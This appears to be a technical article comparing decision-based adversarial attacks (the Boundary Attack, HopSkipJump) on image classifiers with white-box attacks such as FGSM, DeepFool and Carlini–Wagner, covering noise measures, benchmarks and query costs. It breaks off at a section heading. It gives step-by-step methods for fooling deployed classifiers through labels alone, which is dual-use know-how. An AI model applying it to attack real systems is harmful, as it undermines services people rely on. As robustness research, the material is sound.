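# Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks: How Much Noise They Add Compared with White-Box Attacks

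## Access levels, measures of noise, and white-box attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a different output. The difference between the original and altered inputs is called the perturbation, or noise. Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in image classifiers in 2013, and researchers still study it most in images. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives a typical example. VGG-19, a network trained to recognise objects, correctly labels a photograph "tiger cat", but labels it "bus" after a small, well-chosen change to the pixels.

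Attackers differ in how much of the model they can observe. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate which way to change each pixel. In a decision-based attack, which some papers call "hard-label", the attacker can only submit images and read the label that comes back. One would expect the decision-based attacker to add more noise. How much more depends on the number of queries and on two factors that are easy to overlook, the unit in which a paper measures noise and the quality of the white-box attack used for comparison.

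### What the attacker can observe

CIFAR-10 is a research dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cat, dog and ship. Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with a red, a green and a blue value per pixel, so a neural network that classifies them receives 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network computes ten raw scores, called logits, from these numbers, and a softmax function turns the logits into ten probabilities that add up to 1. The label is the class with the highest probability.

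Suppose the network gives a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.70 for cat and 0.20 for dog. In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) define S as the highest probability among the other classes minus the probability of the original class. S measures how close an altered image is to changing the network's label. For the unaltered photograph, S = 0.20 − 0.70 = −0.50. If an altered version gets 0.44 for cat and 0.46 for dog, S = 0.46 − 0.44 = 0.02 and the label has changed. The decision boundary is the set of images for which S = 0.

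An untargeted attack succeeds as soon as S is above zero, whichever wrong class the model predicts. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the new label in advance, say ship, and S becomes the probability of ship minus the highest probability among the other nine classes.

The access levels differ in how much the attacker learns about S. A white-box attacker can compute S and its gradient, which is how S would respond to a small change in each of the 3,072 values. A score-based attacker receives the probabilities, which give the value of S but not its gradient. If a change to the image lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.70 to 0.69, the score-based attacker knows that the change helped. A decision-based attacker learns only the sign of S. The same change leaves the label at "cat", so this attacker learns very little from the query. Labels are informative where they change, so decision-based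 attacks operate mostly close to the decision boundary. Decision-based attacks matter in practice because deployed systems rarely expose their scores, as Brendel and colleagues point out.

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes an adversarial example on a surrogate model, to which they have full access, and then tries it on the target. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark of 59 attacks that don't need the target's weights, treat transfer attacks as a separate category because they need no interaction with the target during the search. Chen and colleagues classify them as decision-based attacks. Brendel and colleagues keep the two separate because a transfer attacker usually needs to know something about the training data. Some attackers blur the distinction by training their surrogate on labels they obtained by querying the target. Separate categories are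 still more useful for comparing noise, because a transfer attack normally uses an amount of noise fixed beforehand and is tested on whether the result fools the target.

The attacker's goal also affects the size of the noise. A perturbation that makes a classifier label a cat as "ship" also succeeds as an untargeted attack, so the smallest targeted perturbation for an image can never be smaller than the smallest untargeted one. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, ran only targeted attacks and chose the target class in three ways, taking a random class, the easiest to reach, or the hardest. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they sampled 100 targets per image to save time. Distances that two papers report for "the Carlini–Wagner attack" may therefore not be comparable.

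### Measuring the noise

Two measures dominate. Write the perturbation as N numbers, δ₁ to δ_N, one for each pixel value. Then

ℓ2 distance = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_N²)

ℓ∞ distance = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δ_N|

Changing one pixel of a greyscale image from black to white gives an ℓ2 distance of 1 and an ℓ∞ distance of 1. Changing four pixels this way raises the ℓ2 distance to 2 but leaves the ℓ∞ distance at 1. A limit on the ℓ∞ distance applies to each pixel separately, however many change. A limit on the ℓ2 distance applies to all the changes together, so an attacker can make a large change in one place by giving up many tiny ones elsewhere, or the reverse.

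That summing over all pixel values makes raw ℓ2 distances hard to compare between datasets. An ImageNet classifier typically takes images of 224×224 pixels, which is 150,528 values, or 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. The same change to every value produces an ℓ2 distance √49 = 7 times as large. To undo this, divide the ℓ2 distance by the square root of the number of values, then multiply by 255 to get grey levels, the steps in which an ordinary image file stores brightness:

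average change = 255 × ℓ2 / √N

Strictly, this is a root-mean-square average, which gives large changes more weight than a plain average would. An ℓ2 distance of 0.56 on a CIFAR-10 image comes to 255 × 0.56 / 55.4, or about 2.6 grey levels per value. An ℓ2 distance of 0.84 on a 224×224 colour image is a larger number but comes to only about 0.55 grey levels per value, and an ordinary 8-bit file can store only whole grey levels.

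| Image size | Pixel values (N) | √N | ℓ2 distance equal to one grey level per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28×28 greyscale | 784 | 28.0 | 0.11 |
| 32×32 colour | 3,072 | 55.4 | 0.22 |
| 224×224 colour | 150,528 | 388.0 | 1.52 |
| 299×299 colour | 268,203 | 517.9 | 2.03 |

Raw ℓ2 distances can be misleading when image sizes differ. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of white-box attacks, uses the standard ℓ2 budgets of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3.0 for ImageNet. Although the ImageNet budget is six times as large, it is slightly stricter per value, at 2.0 grey levels (assuming a 224×224 input) against 2.3 for CIFAR-10.

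Brendel and colleagues use a third measure, the normalised squared distance. For each image they take the square of the ℓ2 distance and divide by N. The score of an attack is the median over all test images:

score = median of (1/N) × (ℓ2 distance)²

Dividing by N removes most of the dependence on image size. Because of the squaring, a score four times as high means only twice the noise. The square root of the score, multiplied by 255, gives the average change in grey levels. A score of 0.000001 has a square root of 0.001, which is about a quarter of a grey level, or an ℓ2 distance of 0.39 on a 224×224 colour image. This assumes pixel values between 0 and 1. Brendel and colleagues describe their own algorithm with pixel values from 0 to 255, but their scores almost certainly use the smaller scale, because their scores for colour images range from roughly 0.00000005 to 0.000025, which on a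 0–255 scale would mean average changes of at most five thousandths of a grey level.

None of these numbers measures how visible a perturbation is. Carlini and Wagner note that no distance of this kind perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person. A perturbation concentrated on a smooth patch of sky may be easier to see than one with the same ℓ2 distance scattered over foliage. ℓ2 is still a reasonable way to compare two attacks on the same images and the same model. Comparisons across datasets require some caution, even with the converted figures, because the models and the number of classes also differ.

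### How white-box attacks use the gradient

Training a network relies on a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The same calculation that trains the weights can also produce the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. One forward pass through the network computes the output, and one backward pass then yields all 3,072 slopes at once. For a small perturbation δ the change in the loss is roughly

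g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_Nδ_N

where gᵢ is the slope for pixel value i. Each term may be tiny. With thousands of terms all pushing the same way, the sum need not be.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes the most direct route. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the sum above is largest when every value moves by the full ε in the direction of its own slope:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

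In a targeted attack, the attacker computes the step from the loss for the target label and subtracts it to make that label more probable. In a well-known demonstration, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces, ε is 0.007, less than two grey levels, and the network labels the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. FGSM needs only one gradient. Carlini and Wagner stress that its designers wanted speed rather than the smallest possible noise. FGSM changes every pixel value by the full ε, even where the change contributes little, so the ℓ2 distance is ε√N (slightly less if any values hit the limit of 0 or 1).

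The approximation behind FGSM holds only for small steps, because the gradient changes as the image changes. The basic iterative method (BIM) therefore takes many smaller steps of size α and computes a new gradient after each one, so it can follow a curved boundary that a single large step would miss. After every step it clips the result so that no value is more than ε away from the original. Projected gradient descent (PGD) works the same way, but commonly starts from a random point inside the permitted range. For an ℓ2 limit, the attack steps along the gradient itself instead of its signs, and shrinks the whole perturbation whenever its length exceeds ε.

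DeepFool estimates the distance to the decision boundary instead of using a preset ε. The estimate would be exact if the network were linear. Suppose the logit for cat exceeds the logit for another class by 2, and the gradient of that gap has length 4. Moving the image in the direction that shrinks the gap fastest would close it after a distance of 2/4 = 0.5. A third class might trail cat by 3, but if the gradient of its gap has length 10, its boundary is only 0.3 away, which makes it nearer despite the lower logit. DeepFool calculates this distance for each class, picks the smallest, and moves the image that far. Because a real network is not linear, the label may not have changed yet, so DeepFool recomputes the gradients at the new point and repeats these steps until it does.

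DeepFool often needs only a few rounds. Brendel and colleagues' scores imply that FGSM's perturbations are only about two to four times as large as DeepFool's in ℓ2 distance when FGSM also searches for the smallest ε that works, although *QShield* (2026) repeats the common description of DeepFool's as often orders of magnitude smaller. DeepFool stops once it has crossed the boundary, so it can miss a closer crossing elsewhere.

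The Carlini–Wagner attack treats the problem as a proper optimisation. It descends from the method of Szegedy and colleagues, who minimised a weighted sum of the squared distance and the loss, and tried different weights until they found the one that gave the closest adversarial example. *TabAttackBench* (2025) gives the Carlini–Wagner objective in general form as

distance between x and x′ + c · z(x′)

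where z is a penalty for not yet having changed the label and c sets its weight. For the ℓ2 version the distance enters squared. In an untargeted attack on the cat photograph, z is the amount by which the logit for cat exceeds the highest other logit, or zero if it no longer does. As long as the network still answers "cat", the gradient of z pushes the image towards the boundary. On the far side z is zero and contributes nothing, so the distance term alone acts and pulls the image back towards the original. The search settles close to the boundary, where the two forces balance.

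The weight c needs tuning. If it is too small, the distance term dominates and the label never changes. If it is too large, the image overshoots the boundary and contains more noise than necessary. Implementations therefore repeat the optimisation for several values of c. According to Brendel and colleagues, the attack also uses the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each variable; several starting points; and a change of variables through the tanh function, which keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. The attack takes far more computation than DeepFool, but it continues to search for smaller noise after its first success.

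### Fixed budgets and minimum distances

FGSM, BIM and PGD start from a limit on the noise and try to cause an error within it. The Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool require an error and try to make the noise small. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, call these two families fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks. In symbols, with f for the label that the model returns:

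fixed budget: minimise L(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

minimum norm: minimise ‖δ‖, subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

Here ‖δ‖ is the chosen distance and L is a quantity that falls as the model moves towards the wrong answer.

The result of a fixed-budget attack is a success rate, such as "82% of images misclassified at ε = 8/255". The size of its perturbations mostly reflects the limit the attacker set. A PGD attack may use its whole allowance on an image that would have been misclassified with a tenth of the noise, since nothing in its objective discourages this. A minimum-norm attack yields a distance for each image, and only such distances show how much noise an attack needs. Decision-based attacks are also minimum-norm attacks. Zheng and colleagues define them by the goal of minimising the distance, while score-based attacks in their scheme work within a fixed budget. The fair white-box comparison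 for HopSkipJump is therefore an attack such as DeepFool or Carlini–Wagner, rather than PGD at a standard ε.

A fixed-budget attack can produce a distance if it is run repeatedly with different budgets. For the ℓ2 version, Cinà and colleagues start at ε = 1, double ε after a failure and halve it after a success until they have one success and one failure, and then repeatedly bisect the interval between them. They allow ten runs per image. Automatic PGD (APGD), a variant that chooses its own step size, was surprisingly among the best attacks in their benchmark, although its designers built it for fixed budgets.

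The success rate at a given ε is the share of images whose distance is at most ε, and the median distance is the ε at which half the attacks succeed. A full curve of accuracy against ε contains more information than either number. This matters because the ranking of models can change with ε. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε on CIFAR-10, 17 defended models moved by at least five places in an ℓ2 ranking.

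### Why every measured distance is an upper bound

Suppose an attack finds an adversarial example at an ℓ2 distance of 0.56. This proves that the smallest possible perturbation is no larger than 0.56. It does not rule out an adversarial example at 0.30 in a direction that the attack never tried. Scionis and colleagues state the relation for each image as

distance found by an attack ≥ true minimum distance

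A lower bound on the noise a model tolerates requires a proof that no adversarial example exists within some radius. Carlini and Wagner describe that approach as sound but substantially harder in practice. So nearly all published figures are upper bounds, and how tight they are depends on how thoroughly the attack searched.

Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first one, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's new attacks succeeded on 100% of the images, showing that the adversarial examples still existed and the earlier attacks had failed to find them.

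Decision-based attacks are sometimes reported to add less noise than white-box attacks. However, an attacker who has the model's weights can compute as many labels as they like, and so can run the decision-based attack unchanged. Given the same computing effort, more access can therefore never make the best available attack worse. If the white-box figure is higher, the particular white-box attack was poor, its settings were poor, or it stopped too early, so the result is not evidence against using gradients.

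AttackBench gives an unusually direct measurement of how much poor settings can weaken an attack, because it runs different software versions of the same attack on the same model. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and allowed each 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For each attack, they plotted the share of images that the model still classified correctly as ε grew. They then compared the area under this curve with the area for a hypothetical best attack, which uses the smallest distance that any attack in the pool found for each image. A score of 100 means that an attack matched this pooled best on every image. The score is not a ratio of distances, so a score of 50 does not mean that an attack needed twice the noise.

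On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, three versions of the ℓ2 Carlini–Wagner attack scored about 96, while the ART version scored 84.8 and the TorchAttacks version scored 65.3. Cinà and colleagues found one cause in the ART code, which computes the gradients of two logits separately and so needs two backward passes where one would do. The TorchAttacks version used only about a fifth of the passes available to it. The low scores are partly due to the benchmark's budget, since the attack usually runs for much longer by default. Even so, a researcher who relied on the TorchAttacks version would have concluded that the network was considerably more robust than it is.

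DeepFool scored between 48 and 67 on the same network. On a network whose defence obscures the gradients, all three versions of DeepFool scored around 1. One of them found an adversarial example for every image, but at distances far larger than necessary. APGD, also a gradient-based attack, scored 95.8 on that network. If DeepFool were the only white-box attack in the comparison, a decision-based attack could easily look better than gradient-based ones.

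### The strongest white-box attacks today

No attack ranked first in every AttackBench setting. APGD and decoupled direction and norm (DDN) tied for the best ℓ2 score averaged over five CIFAR-10 networks, at 92.9, and DDN also came first on ImageNet. DDN uses only the direction of the gradient. After each step it rescales the perturbation to a chosen length, which it shortens slightly after a success and extends after a failure. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) applies much the same idea to several distance measures. *HO-FMN* (2024) describes FMN as a search for the smallest ε at which misclassification is possible, and makes its loss, optimiser and step-size schedule interchangeable so that researchers can tune them for a given model. Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all the top attacks normalise the gradient in some way, and that none of the first-placed attacks uses a fixed step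 size.

An attack's performance can vary widely between networks, which an average doesn't show. ALMA, an augmented Lagrangian attack, scored 98.9 on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, tied for first place, but only 37.6 on the one with obscured gradients. This is a reason to combine several attacks and keep the smallest perturbation for each image.

Scionis and colleagues did this systematically, using a greedy procedure to divide a fixed number of passes among seven minimum-norm attacks on 30 defended models. For ℓ2, the procedure selected ALMA, APGD_min (their own minimum-norm version of APGD) and primal-dual gradient descent (PDGD), with PDGD receiving roughly half of the largest budget of 12,000 passes. ALMA and PDGD both build on the idea behind Carlini–Wagner, but they adjust the weight on misclassification during the run and so avoid repeating the whole optimisation for each value of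 c. DDN, also one of the seven, received no passes, perhaps because it finds few perturbations that the selected attacks miss, so it isn't necessarily a weak attack.

They compared their combinations with AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks used in the best-known public ranking of robust models. At 4,000 passes, the ℓ2 combination already matched or beat AutoAttack's score on 12 of 13 models that were not used to build it. On one ImageNet model, at an ℓ2 budget of 3.0, AutoAttack left 20.3% of the images correctly classified and the largest combination left 15.5%, so AutoAttack had overstated the model's robustness by nearly five percentage points.

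These benchmarks count each forward or backward pass through a model the attacker holds as one query. In work on decision-based attacks, a query is a request for one label from someone else's system. A backward pass returns a derivative for every pixel value, while a label request returns only a single class, so query counts from the two literatures are not comparable.

Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack, the first decision-based attack to work on ImageNet, with three white-box attacks, FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. The pool of Scionis and colleagues omits the last two. A decision-based attack that performs as well as these three has matched the white-box attacks of 2017, but stronger white-box attacks have appeared since. Neither AttackBench nor *Adversarial Frontiers* includes a decision-based attack in its pool. Scionis and colleagues count this as a limitation, because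 a test that uses only gradient-based attacks cannot fairly assess a defence that hides its gradients or contains steps with no gradient.

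## From heavy noise to a nearby image: the Boundary Attack

An attacker who sees only labels cannot compute the model's gradient or estimate it at the original image. Decision-based attacks therefore usually start from an image that already has the wrong label, often a very noisy one, and remove noise step by step while keeping that label.

### Why a label gives no slope to follow

A score-based attacker can estimate a slope without seeing the model's weights by changing one pixel value slightly and dividing the change in the output by the change in the pixel value. An attacker who sees only labels gets the same label, such as "cat", before and after the change, so the estimated slope is zero for nearly every pixel value in nearly every image.

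Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) show in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* that if the attacker puts labels into the Carlini–Wagner objective in place of logits, the penalty for not having changed the label becomes a step function. The penalty has one value everywhere on the "cat" side of the decision boundary and another everywhere on the far side, so gradient descent has no slope to follow on either side.

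At the boundary, a tiny step in almost any direction puts the image on one side or the other, so a single query shows which side that direction leads to. Given one adversarial image, the attacker can find a point on the boundary by binary search. They query the midpoint of the line between the original and the adversarial image, keep the half in which the label changes, and repeat. Ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the line's length.

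### Why the first adversarial image is far away

Suppose the boundary near the original image is flat and the shortest route to it has length r. Let n be the direction of that route, written as a vector of length 1. An attacker who doesn't know n moves in some other direction v, also of length 1. Only the part of v that points along n brings the image closer to the boundary, and the size of that part is the inner product v·n = v₁n₁ + v₂n₂ + … + v_d n_d, where d is the number of pixel values. The attacker reaches the boundary after a distance t for which

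t × (v·n) = r, so t = r / (v·n)

If v = n, the distance is r. For a random v, rotate the coordinates so that n is the first axis. The inner product is then simply the first coordinate of v. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square is 1/d on average. A typical inner product therefore has a size of about 1/√d, which gives

typical distance in a random direction ≈ r√d

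A 224×224 colour image has d = 150,528 pixel values, so √d is about 388. Brendel and colleagues' score for the Boundary Attack on ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of 0.12. If the boundary is 0.12 away in the best direction, it is about 0.12 × 388 ≈ 47 away in a typical random direction. That is an average change of 31 grey levels per pixel value, compared with 0.08 in the best direction.

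The distance varies widely around this typical value. Half of all random directions lead away from a flat boundary and never reach it. Among the rest, the median distance is about 1.5 times r√d, or roughly 70 in this example. A real classifier has boundaries with many other classes, so random noise has more chances to cross one at a shorter distance.

Chen and colleagues measured a distance of the same order of magnitude. They started the Boundary Attack on a ResNet-50 by blending uniform random noise into each photograph until its label changed, and after 1,000 queries the median distance was still 36.86. This is only a rough check, because blending in uniform noise also pulls a photograph towards mid-grey, and the attack had already used 1,000 queries to remove noise.

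Keeping the best of many random directions helps little. In the flat example, the best of 1,000 directions would still need a distance of about 15, and the best of a million about 10, because directions with a large component along n are extremely rare. *Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of pure guessing in a competition against defended models, with 64×64 colour images and 1,000 queries per image. The attack drew random points on a sphere around the original and shrank the sphere whenever it found an adversarial example. The median distance was 11.15, or about 26 grey levels per pixel value.

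### Where curvature changes the estimate

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved a more general version of the √d result in *Robustness of classifiers*. They studied the smallest perturbation that changes the label within a random m-dimensional subspace. For flat boundaries, its length is about √(d/m) times the shortest distance, with high probability. The single random direction above is the case m = 1, although the theorem's constants are loose for so small an m. If m is one hundredth of d, the factor is only 10. An attacker who can search well within a small random subspace therefore needs far less noise than one who picks a direction at random.

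Real boundaries are curved, and even slight curvature can matter because a random direction runs almost parallel to the boundary for a long way. At a sideways distance t, a surface with radius of curvature R deviates from its tangent plane by about t²/(2R). For t = r√d, this is r²d/(2R), which is small compared with r only if R is much larger than rd/2. In the ResNet-50 example, rd/2 is about 9,000, while the space of valid images is only 388 from corner to corner. Random noise reaches the boundary sooner than the flat estimate suggests if the boundary bends towards the original image, and later or not at all if it bends away.

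Fawzi and colleagues' theorem for curved boundaries has a condition of this kind. For a single random direction in the same example, the condition would require a radius of curvature of at least 90,000. They estimated from two-dimensional cross-sections of the boundary that the condition holds when m is about a thousandth of d. They did not measure curvature in all dimensions, which is hard to do. So the theorem does not by itself establish the √d factor for real networks and fully random noise.

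Their direct measurements are more convincing. Across 1,000 images with m = d/100, the measured distance averaged 1.04 times the predicted distance for VGG-19 and 1.10 times for a small CIFAR-10 network. For a single random direction, they show one example, a photograph of a cauliflower that a network labels "artichoke" after either random or worst-case noise is added. Only the random noise is plainly visible. Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, later extended the theory to several other kinds of random noise and found that their bounds accurately predicted the behaviour of deep image classifiers. A review, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), also describes the boundary as relatively far from the image in most random cross-sections.

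*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) reports that the boundary is almost flat along most directions and clearly curved along a few, which different images share. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) uses curvature to explain why a single pattern can change a network's label on many different images, which a model with flat boundaries cannot fully explain. The √d estimate therefore applies to unstructured noise. Noise concentrated in patterns the network is sensitive to can change the label at a shorter distance, and some later decision-based attacks use this.

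### How the Boundary Attack removes the noise

The Boundary Attack starts from an adversarial image. For an untargeted attack, Brendel and colleagues draw every pixel value at random and try again if the model returns the original label. *Foolbox* (2017), the software package that contains the reference implementation, defaults to blending, the method Chen and colleagues used. Blending gives a closer starting image, since an image of pure uniform noise typically lies at an ℓ2 distance of at least 112 from any 224×224 photograph.

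Random noise rarely produces one particular label out of 1,000, so a targeted attack starts from a real image of the target class. Brunner and colleagues searched the ImageNet validation set for the target-class image closest to the original, then ran a binary search towards the boundary, which usually took fewer than ten queries.

Let D be the current distance from the original. Each round of the attack then works as follows:

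1. Draw a random number from a normal distribution for each pixel value, and scale the whole set so that its length is δD, where δ is a small fraction.
2. Add this perturbation to the current image and project the result onto the sphere of radius D around the original. The image has moved sideways, and the amount of noise is unchanged.
3. Query the label. If the image is no longer adversarial, discard the proposal and draw a new one.
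4. If it is still adversarial, move it towards the original by εD, where ε is another small fraction, and query again. Keep the new image only if it is still adversarial.

The attack also clips pixel values to the permitted range. According to Brunner and colleagues, the suggested value in the original code is 0.01 for both δ and ε. With these values, an accepted round at a distance of 47 moves the image 0.47 sideways and 0.47 inwards, leaving a distance of about 46.5.

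The sideways step is necessary because an image on the boundary usually cannot move straight towards the original without regaining the original label. Some sideways steps lead deeper into the adversarial region, which leaves room for a small step towards the original. The attack can check only whether the image is still adversarial after that step, not how deep it was beforehand.

The attack adjusts both fractions as it runs. If the boundary is roughly flat over the length of a sideways step, about half of all random sideways steps should keep the image adversarial. If far fewer do, the step is too long for the local shape of the boundary, so the attack reduces δ. If close to half or more do, it increases δ. It adjusts ε similarly, based on how often inward steps succeed, although Brendel and colleagues give no target percentage for those. The attack has converged when ε approaches zero,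 meaning that even tiny inward steps fail.

Even when the attack converges, it may not have found the closest adversarial example. When Brendel and colleagues attacked the same image ten times, the runs ended at two clearly different perturbations of similar size. Cheng and colleagues also point out that the method is not guaranteed to converge.

The attack uses only whether an image is adversarial, so the attacker can define "adversarial" freely. Brendel and colleagues demonstrated this on two commercial Clarifai models, one for brand names and one for celebrities. They counted the attack as a success if the model returned a different name or none. Most of the scores correspond to changes of roughly 8 to 25 grey levels per pixel value, far more than on the ImageNet models, although a few images needed only changes as tiny as those on ImageNet.

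### How many queries it takes

In tests on 20 images with ResNet-50, Brendel and colleagues found that the Boundary Attack needed 1.2 million forward passes on average. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes, and DeepFool needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes. If every round of the Boundary Attack had reduced the distance by 1%, the distance would have fallen from 47 to 0.12 in about 600 rounds.

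Much of the difference comes from the end of the walk, where progress becomes extremely slow. On a flat boundary, by the same 1/√d argument as before, a typical successful sideways step takes the image deeper by about δ√(D² − r²)/√d. An inward step of εD uses up εr of that depth. The largest inward step that normally succeeds is therefore

ε ≈ δ × √(D² − r²) / (r√d)

With r = 0.12 and D = 47, ε can be about as large as δ. When D falls to 0.24, twice the minimum, ε can be only about 0.0045 times δ. The attack must also reduce δ, because a long step around the sphere curves back across a flat boundary.

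An attacker who only wants noise that people won't notice can stop much earlier. In one targeted example, Brendel and colleagues turned a photograph of a Dalmatian into one of a tiger cat while the model continued to classify it as a Dalmatian. After around 10,000 queries, a person would see a cat and no trace of the dog.

The attack can also be slow at the start. In Chen and colleagues' untargeted ImageNet test, the median distance fell only from 36.86 after 1,000 queries to 31.95 after 5,000, then to 2.71 by 20,000. The calculation for a flat boundary does not predict this slow start. Poor tuning may be part of the reason, since Brunner and colleagues found the success statistics used for tuning too noisy to be useful below 15,000 queries. Their replacement rule shrinks both steps after repeated failures and restores them after a success. They set δ to 0.05 and ε to 0.002. Even so, only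 33% of their 1,000 targeted attacks on 299×299 images came within an ℓ2 distance of 25.89, about 13 grey levels per pixel value, after 15,000 queries.

Results for the Boundary Attack differ a lot between papers. Cheng and colleagues report an average distance of 3.77 on a ResNet-50 after about 261,000 queries, which is larger than the median Chen and colleagues report after 20,000. A few difficult images affect an average more than a median, but that may not explain the whole gap. Brunner and colleagues got better results from the original attack than earlier papers had, and suggest their starting images or step sizes as the cause.

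### What the attack throws away

If the boundary is flat and a sideways proposal leads back to the original label, the opposite direction leads deeper into the adversarial region. The Boundary Attack does not use this information. It discards the failed proposal and draws the next one from the same distribution, in which all sideways directions are equally likely.

The Boundary Attack also makes little use of its successes. An accepted proposal moves the image but doesn't change how the attack draws the next direction. The past success rate affects only the step lengths, so after 100,000 queries the attack still draws directions as blindly as at the start. This is especially wasteful because the attack tunes δ with the aim of making success and failure roughly equally likely, which is when a yes-or-no answer is most informative.

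*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) likewise attributes the Boundary Attack's very low query efficiency to its blind search. Brendel and colleagues themselves suggested in 2017 that the attack could learn from its recent successes and failures. Chen and colleagues identify rejected proposals as one source of inefficiency, and their HopSkipJump attack uses such rejections when estimating the gradient's direction.

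### The same walk with true gradients

Two years after the Boundary Attack, *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) introduced a white-box attack that follows the boundary in the same way but computes its direction from the model's gradient. Comparing the two attacks shows fairly well what the gradient contributes.

In their experiments, the 2019 attack starts from the closest image that the model labels differently and runs a binary search of at most ten steps to reach the boundary. It then computes the gradient of the gap between the log-probabilities of the two competing classes. On the boundary this gradient, b, is perpendicular to the surface, so a single backward pass supplies the direction that the Boundary Attack lacks. With x for the original and x′ for the current image, the attack chooses the step s that solves

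minimise ‖x − (x′ + s)‖, subject to b·s = c, ‖s‖² ≤ ρ, and all pixel values between 0 and 1

The number c comes from the current size of the gap, and the condition b·s = c puts the new image on the boundary if the boundary is flat. The limit ρ, called the trust region, keeps the step short enough that treating the boundary as flat is reasonable. If the boundary were flat and there were no such limits, one step would reach the closest adversarial example. The attack recomputes b after each step to account for a curved boundary.

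For ℓ2 distances, this attack usually came close to convergence after 10 to 20 queries, each of which can include a gradient. Its median distance on ResNet-50 was 0.13, almost the same as the 0.12 implied by the Boundary Attack's score two years earlier. Using the gradient made little difference to the final distance, but it reduced the number of model evaluations by a factor of at least 60,000.

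The comparison is not perfectly controlled. The two papers used different test images, and the 2019 attack also uses the size of the gap and has a better method for choosing its steps. The Boundary Attack fully converged after its 1.2 million passes, while the newer attack only came close to convergence in its 10 to 20 queries. The newer attack's best settings were also selected separately for each number of queries. These differences probably explain only a small part of such a large factor. Since one gradient contains 150,528 slopes, a reduction of roughly this size is plausible.

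Following the boundary also seems to help attackers who have gradients. On a handwritten-digit classifier trained to resist attacks, the 2019 attack reached a median ℓ2 distance of 1.15, compared with 3.24 for Carlini–Wagner and 1.59 for DDN. But on the undefended ResNet-50, Carlini–Wagner was nearly as good, at 0.14. The 2019 paper's explanation is that gradients are most reliable near the boundary, while an attack that starts at the original image may have to cross regions where a defence has made gradients useless.

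An attack that uses true gradients still depends on its starting point. The results of the 2019 attack were about 15% to 19% worse with a single setting and one run per image instead of five. A white-box attacker can easily repeat a walk of 20 queries, but a decision-based attacker has to send many more queries to the target for every restart.

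## HopSkipJump step by step

HopSkipJump, by Chen and colleagues, also moves along the decision boundary, but it estimates the gradient's direction from the model's labels. It does this in batches, testing many tiny random changes to an image on the boundary and combining the resulting labels.

### One iteration

Let x* be the original image and x′ an altered version. The attacker sees only the sign of S, so each query returns one value of

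φ(x′) = +1 if S(x′) > 0, and −1 otherwise

An image is adversarial if φ is +1. The starting images are of the same kinds as for the Boundary Attack: the original blended with noise for an untargeted run, and a photograph of the target class, here picked at random, for a targeted one. (The paper's summary of the algorithm appears to swap these two starting images, but its experiments use them as described here.)

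Call the current adversarial image x̃, and let d be the number of pixel values. Iteration t of the ℓ2 version works as follows:

1. Run a binary search on the straight line between x̃ and x*. Stop when the remaining interval is no longer than a fraction θ = 1/d^(3/2) of the line, and keep the adversarial end of it. This is the boundary image x_t.
2. Draw B = 100√t random directions u₁, …, u_B, each of length 1. Query the label of x_t + δu for each of them, where δ = ‖x̃ − x*‖ / d.
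3. Average the directions, counting each one with a plus sign if its test image was adversarial and a minus sign if it was not:

 g = (1/B) × [φ(x_t + δu₁)u₁ + … + φ(x_t + δu_B)u_B]

The attack scales g to length 1 to get v, then moves to x_t + ξv, starting with ξ = ‖x_t − x*‖ / √t. If the new image has the original label, the attack halves ξ and tries again until the image is adversarial. That image becomes the x̃ of the next iteration.

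A last binary search after the final iteration gives the output. The attack also clips pixel values to the permitted range throughout.

### Why a step away from the original helps

The step in part 4 moves the image deeper into the adversarial region and usually further from the original. The noise shrinks only in the next binary search, because the line back to the original now crosses the boundary at a different place.

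Suppose the boundary is flat, its closest point is 3 away from the original, and v is perpendicular to it. The current image is on the boundary, 4 to the side of that closest point, so its distance from the original is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The first step has length 5/√1 = 5, which moves the image to 3 + 5 = 8 from the original in the perpendicular direction, still 4 to the side. The line from the original to this new position crosses the boundary 3/8 of the way along, where the sideways distance is 4 × 3/8 = 1.5. The new distance is √(3² + 1.5²) = 3.35. The next three iterations reduce it to 3.11, 3.05 and 3.02.

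If the closest point is r away, an iteration with a perfect direction multiplies the sideways distance by r / (r + ξ). At that rate, four iterations are nearly enough on a flat boundary, and almost all the difficulty is in finding v.

### How far away to test

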